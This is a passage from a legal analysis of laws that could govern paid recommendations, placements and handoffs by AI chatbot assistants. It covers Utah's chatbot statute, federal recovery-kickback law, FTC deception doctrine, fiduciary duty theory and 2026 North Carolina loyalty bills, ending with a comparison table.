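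The statute also has an exception that may undo some of this. Nothing in the advertising section prohibits a chatbot from recommending "assistance from a licensed professional, including a specific licensed professional". This is obviously meant to let Haven tell a user in danger to call a particular therapist without breaking advertising law. But the exception does not mention payment, and a lawyer is a licensed professional. An operator could therefore argue that Haven may read her story and recommend a named partner at Marlow, in return for payment from Marlow, without disclosing anything.

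I expect an enforcer to reply that a paid recommendation is an advertisement, as the disclosure rule implies, and that the legislature meant to protect honest advice.

 The text does not settle it, and a legislature that copied the exception could do so by adding the word "unpaid".

Utah also bars Haven from selling or sharing her messages or her identifiable health information, with exceptions for health information that a health care provider requests with her consent, information she asks Haven to send to her health plan, and sharing that the app needs in order to work. A law firm fits none of these exceptions, so Haven could not sell Marlow a transcript even if she agreed. However, the definition of a mental health chatbot excludes software that only analyses what a person writes in order to connect her with a human therapist. A service that only does this matching can therefore fall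 outside the whole chapter, including the advertising rules, even if the therapists pay for each patient.

The state's consumer protection division enforces the chapter and can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation. A court can also take away the money the supplier made and pay it to injured consumers. The chapter gives users no right to sue, so a user has to persuade the division to act.

### Prison for selling patients

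Congress went further for addiction treatment, where brokers had been selling patients to rehabilitation centres. The Eliminating Kickbacks in Recovery Act of 2018 appears in the U.S. Code as *Illegal remunerations for referrals to recovery homes, clinical treatment facilities, and laboratories*. For services covered by a health care benefit program, anyone who knowingly and willfully pays for a referral to one of these facilities commits a crime, and so does anyone who knowingly and willfully "solicits or receives" the payment. Each occurrence carries up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $200,000.

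If a man tells an assistant that he wants to stop drinking, and a rehabilitation centre pays the operator $500 for each insured patient it sends, the operator would be guilty even without a medical licence, because it has taken money for referring a patient. Telling him about the $500 would not change this, because none of the Act's exceptions depends on informing the patient. One exception covers employees and contractors whose pay doesn't vary with the number of people they refer, the number of tests or the amount billed. Congress, like New Jersey's committees on lead sellers, was worried about pay that rises with each client.

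The Act is harder to apply to advertising. In *United States of America v. Mark Schena* (2025), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a laboratory operator who had paid marketers to bring in business. According to Kim's *In a Case of First Impression, Circuit Court Affirms EKRA Conviction* (2026), the court held that the Act covers payments to marketers who never deal with patients, but that paying them a percentage of revenue is not a crime in itself. The crime is using undue influence to get referrals. Venable's *EKRA Has Teeth* (2025) notes that the court found it sufficient to pay marketers a percentage and direct them to mislead the people making referrals about the tests and the need for them, but left open what other conduct would qualify.

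On that reasoning, a labelled ad for the rehabilitation centre is probably lawful. If an assistant tells the man he needs residential care, and does so because the centre pays for admissions, the advice is at serious risk of being unlawful. Cases in between, such as a neutral list with the centre at the top, are uncertain.

The prosecutions so far mostly involve cruder methods. In one scheme, recruiters bribed people with drug addictions to enter treatment. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, reports in *California Man Sentenced to 15 Months in Prison* that a California doctor received that sentence for conspiring to violate the Act. Prosecutors did not rely on the new law alone. Other participants pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges under fraud law or the Travel Act, according to a Department of Justice announcement.

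Under a ban like this, no one has to argue about whether the patient understood a label. The ban also stops payments that might have helped someone find a bed, a drawback Jackson's opponents warned about in England. Congress accepted that drawback for a narrow group of facilities and did not extend the ban to hospitals or law firms.

### Advertising that looks like advice

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in most trades, including the sale of legal referrals. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer, acting reasonably in the circumstances, about something likely to affect her choice. The FTC need not prove that the company intended to deceive or that anyone lost money.

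In a 2015 policy statement, the FTC applied this test to advertisements that look like something else. Even if every claim in an ad is true, the ad can be deceptive because people don't recognize it as an ad. "Marlow has handled crash cases for twenty years" may be accurate, but in an assistant's advice it misleads the woman about whose message it is.

The closest precedent is the FTC's 2020 settlement with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The FTC alleged that LendEDU called its rankings objective while selling higher positions to the companies it ranked. The CFPB's circular cites a similar complaint from 2017, in which the FTC accused Blue Global of promising borrowers the best loan terms and then selling their applications indiscriminately. An operator that promises, as OpenAI does, that ads don't influence answers would be doing what the FTC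 alleged LendEDU did if it secretly let companies pay to influence them.

Two features of deception law help protect vulnerable users. When a company aims a practice at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, and its 1983 statement gives terminally ill people as an example. For a context hint about people in hospital after a crash, that member is someone in pain and possibly on morphine. The FTC also doesn't accept that a late disclosure cures a misleading first contact. If a button reading "Connect me with a lawyer" misleads the user, Marlow's clerk can't correct that by mentioning the fee later on the phone.

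An early and clear disclosure satisfies this law, provided people notice and understand it. An operator that openly announced "Marlow pays us to recommend it" could therefore keep recommending Marlow over a better firm, as long as it didn't lie about either firm. The woman can't sue under the federal Act, which only the government enforces. Many state consumer laws let individuals sue over similar deception, but she may have to prove that the deception caused her a loss, and she would have trouble showing what the assistant would have said without the payment.

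### Advice, trust and dependence

A fiduciary is someone the law requires to put another person's interests first in some matter. Lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries because of their position. Courts can also find a fiduciary duty in the facts of a relationship, though the test varies by state. Usually the woman would have to show that she placed special trust in the operator, and that the operator knowingly accepted it and so gained influence over her decision. Ordinary dealings between a business and its customers rarely create this duty.

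An operator would point to its terms of service and to the billion other people who use the same product. The woman's best reply is that the advice was specific to her. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court let a man publish investment newsletters without registering as an adviser, because he sent the same general advice to every subscriber. The Court contrasted this with the person-to-person relationship between an adviser and a client. A page of tips on insurers' releases resembles the newsletter, but an assistant, though not a person, resembles the adviser when it asks about her injuries, remembers her rent arrears and tells her what to do about Friday's deadline.

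If a court accepted this argument, she would have a strong claim, because a fiduciary generally has to give up a secret profit even if the other person lost nothing. She could recover Marlow's $300 from the operator without proving that Marlow had handled her case badly. That would help someone in Molly Glass's position, who was satisfied with the result but still wronged. A "Sponsored" label would not be enough disclosure, because the operator would need her informed consent to the particular conflict. It is doubtful that a patient on morphine could give that consent by tapping a button.

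Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed a more general version in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). Online companies know a great deal about their users, encourage users to trust them, and use that knowledge in ways users cannot see. Balkin argued that these companies should therefore owe users duties somewhat like those of doctors and lawyers, though weaker. They could still earn money from advertising, but they could not win a person's trust and then use her information against her. He also thought governments have more freedom to regulate how professionals treat their clients' information than to regulate speech in general, which would help a state defend such a law under the First Amendment.

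*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen, argues that fiduciary duties to users would divide directors' loyalties. Directors already owe duties to the corporation and its shareholders, and a company that relies on targeted advertising profits by exploiting the users it is supposed to serve. Khan and Pozen also consider the comparison with doctors too generous to the companies. Patients need a doctor's expert judgment about their own bodies, while a social network's users mostly want to see their friends' posts, and the network itself creates much of their dependence. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague duty would leave the business model unchanged and make stronger measures, such as breaking up companies or banning some kinds of advertising, seem unnecessary.

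The comparison with doctors works better for an assistant than for a social network, because the woman is asking for judgment about her own situation. The objection about divided loyalty remains as strong. Balkin's supporters can answer that a corporation must obey the law whatever its shareholders would prefer, but that answer helps only if the law is clear enough for directors to know what they must give up.

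### Loyalty bills in 2026

A North Carolina bill would turn the idea into law. Senate Bill 963, the North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), would bar a company offering a chatbot from designing it or processing data in ways that "significantly conflict" with users' best interests. Separate clauses would forbid influencing users toward results against their interests and would require loyalty in personalizing content and in giving third parties access to users' data. An injured user could sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and no terms of service could waive the user's rights. Senator Burgin introduced the bill, and the Senate referred it to its rules committee on 4 May 2026.

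The bill illustrates Khan and Pozen's worry about vagueness. It defines best interests as those "affected by the entrustment of data, labor, or attention", which identifies which interests count but not what would serve them best. If Marlow is as good as any other firm nearby, the operator can argue that recommending it for money did not work against anyone's interests. A traditional fiduciary could not make that argument, because the rule against secret profits applies even when the advice is good. Under the bill, the woman might have to prove that Marlow was the wrong choice, which is the fact she is least able to judge.

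She might also lose her evidence, because the bill would require chatbots in fields including law and health to delete messages irreversibly after 30 days. A separate duty to keep conversations for at least 60 days excludes those containing sensitive information, such as an account of her injuries. The bill gives her two years to sue after she discovers a violation, but unless she saved a copy, the recommendation would be gone long before she heard that Marlow had paid for it.

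*Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026) describes a similar duty in an earlier North Carolina bill, Senate Bill 624. In a list of state chatbot bills last updated on 20 May 2026, Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* classed only that bill under "Duty of Loyalty". Senator Batch tried to add a loyalty duty to another bill through the North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026), but the copy of the amendment is stamped "TABLED".

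States have been readier to pass narrower rules. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) list the common themes of a dozen enacted laws, which do not include loyalty: telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises, and not passing chatbots off as licensed professionals. A New York bill, described in Keckley's *NY Bill Would Expand Liability For Chatbot Operators* (2026), would make operators liable for advice reserved for lawyers and other licensed professionals. That might lead operators to keep their assistants from discussing the release at all.

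Other proposals focus on data. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) offers states a model law that would extend Utah's ban on choosing ads from users' messages to every chatbot. It defines an advertisement broadly enough to include a paid sentence in the assistant's own reply. It would also ban the sale of chat logs, but a user could still direct the operator to send hers to a third party if the operator asked her clearly and separately and made refusing as easy as agreeing. Those terms could allow a carefully designed handoff to Marlow, but not an ordinary separate ad matched to the woman's conversation. *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that members of Congress have proposed banning the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems. Such a ban could cover the woman's account of her injuries.

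The next table applies the main routes to the four designs. Each row assumes that the law covers what the provider sells and regulates companies like the operator.

| Route | Separate ad | Paid placement | Paid recommendation | Paid handoff | Does disclosure satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on abusive financial practices | Normally allowed | Risky if payment affects the order | Risky | Risky if the highest bidder gets the user | Only if it makes her reliance unreasonable |
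| Utah's chatbot statute | Banned if her messages bring it up | Same | Same, unless the exception for professionals applies | Her messages may not be sold, with few exceptions | No, if her messages were used |
| Recovery kickback Act | Probably allowed | Uncertain | Probably a crime if paid per patient | Probably a crime if paid per patient | No |
| Deception law | Allowed if recognizable | Deceptive if it looks unpaid | Deceptive if the payment is hidden | Deceptive if she doesn't know who is paying | Yes, if people notice and understand it |
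| Fiduciary duty, if a court finds one | Probably allowed | Breach without consent | Breach without consent | Breach without consent | Only with informed consent |
| North Carolina's Senate Bill 963 | Depends on her interests | Same | Same | Same | Not by itself |

A narrower duty of loyalty could avoid much of the vagueness in the North Carolina bill. It would forbid an operator to let a provider's payment change what the assistant tells a user about whom to hire. Nobody would have to decide which lawyer was best for the woman. An inspector with access to the system could check compliance using Qiu and Mei's comparison of paid and unpaid replies. Directors would also know which income they had to refuse. The rule would not address Utah's other concern, that an operator can leave its answers unchanged and still sell advertising space next to what users confide.
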